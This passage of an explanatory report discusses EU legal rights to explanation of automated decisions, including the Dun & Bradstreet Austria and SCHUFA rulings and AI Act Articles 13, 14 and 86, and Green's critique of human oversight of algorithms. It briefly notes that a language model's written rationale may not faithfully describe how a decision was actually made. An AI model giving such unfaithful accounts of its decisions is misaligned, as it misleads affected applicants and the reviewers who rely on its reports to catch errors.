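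That court appointed an expert, who thought the woman should receive the formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated in the same way, so that she could check the answer. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that people are entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula does not satisfy this, and neither does a description of every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. But a company must still explain its system, however complex it is.

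The judges suggested it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, an applicant might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for two more years. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

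The ruling's words "actually applied" matter most for narratives. A company that sends customers a language model's rationale takes a legal risk, because the rationale may not faithfully describe how the decision was made. The ruling requires prose that is both faithful and readable, which is much easier to provide for a short list of rules.

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, a limit that affects most of the systems in the experiments. Its main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the result. A lending decision falls outside the rule if a loan officer really considers the case, but may not if the officer approves everything. In 2023, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Once the AI Act's right applies,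 it will also cover decisions that a person genuinely reviews, which is probably its main addition to the GDPR. A commentary from AlgoSoc likewise concludes that the newer right can be useful despite the overlap.

| Provision | Who receives the information | What they should be able to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Interpret the output and use the system properly |
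| AI Act, Article 14 | The reviewer | Recognise the system's limits and override it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected by a decision based on AI output | Understand the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person affected by a solely automated decision | Understand how the system used their data, and contest the result |

These provisions do not require the reviewer and the applicant to read the same text, or to read it at the same time. The reviewer needs information before deciding, mainly about where the recommendation could be wrong, while the applicant needs to know afterwards what led to the outcome. A lender could show its officers a bare verdict with a warning about missing data and still send every refused applicant a full account of the reasons. Using one AI-written paragraph for both is cheaper but may not serve either reader well.

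### Green's criticism of human oversight

Laws like Article 14 assume that people can oversee these systems if they have the right information and authority. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that policymakers relied on this assumption without testing it. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, and that explanations can make errors harder to catch. The policies therefore give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system because a person will check it, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

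Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. Walter (2023) applies similar reasoning to the AI Act and recommends using human overseers only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand. He goes too far in claiming that the Act gives no consideration to human error, since Article 14 mentions automation bias, though asking reviewers to remain aware of the bias is a weak remedy.

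The Allegheny workers are the best counterexample to the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. If the county had let the tool decide, a database fault could have left families with a dangerous history unvisited. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people in the process can guard against such failures if they have the autonomy to contradict the tool. Their study predates Green's article, so it isn't a reply to him, and it describes one unusually favourable case. The workers had their own evidence, experience from before the tool was introduced and real power to disagree, which is much more than a reviewer has with two and a half minutes and a 200-word rationale.

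Human review can also be defended as a way for people to be heard. The GDPR gives people subject to certain automated decisions the right to human intervention and to put their case. A person who listens to a refused applicant may be worth having even if the final decisions are, on average, no more accurate. Green's criticism applies when an agency presents that person as proof that the system is safe.

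Spatola reports that the American states of Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are developing rules for public-sector AI that include inventories of systems, impact assessments and human review. He warns against confusing "human presence with human judgment", and recommends that agencies monitor over-reliance after a system goes live and make sure that staff can override it in practice. His position is close to Green's, but he would improve human review, whereas Green would stop treating it as the main safeguard.

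Green's standard of evidence would be hard to meet for narratives. A supplier would have to show that reviewers reject more wrong recommendations with the explanation than without it, in the kind of work the agency wants the system for. Even a conscientious supplier might struggle to show this for decisions such as refused loans, where the right answer may never become known.
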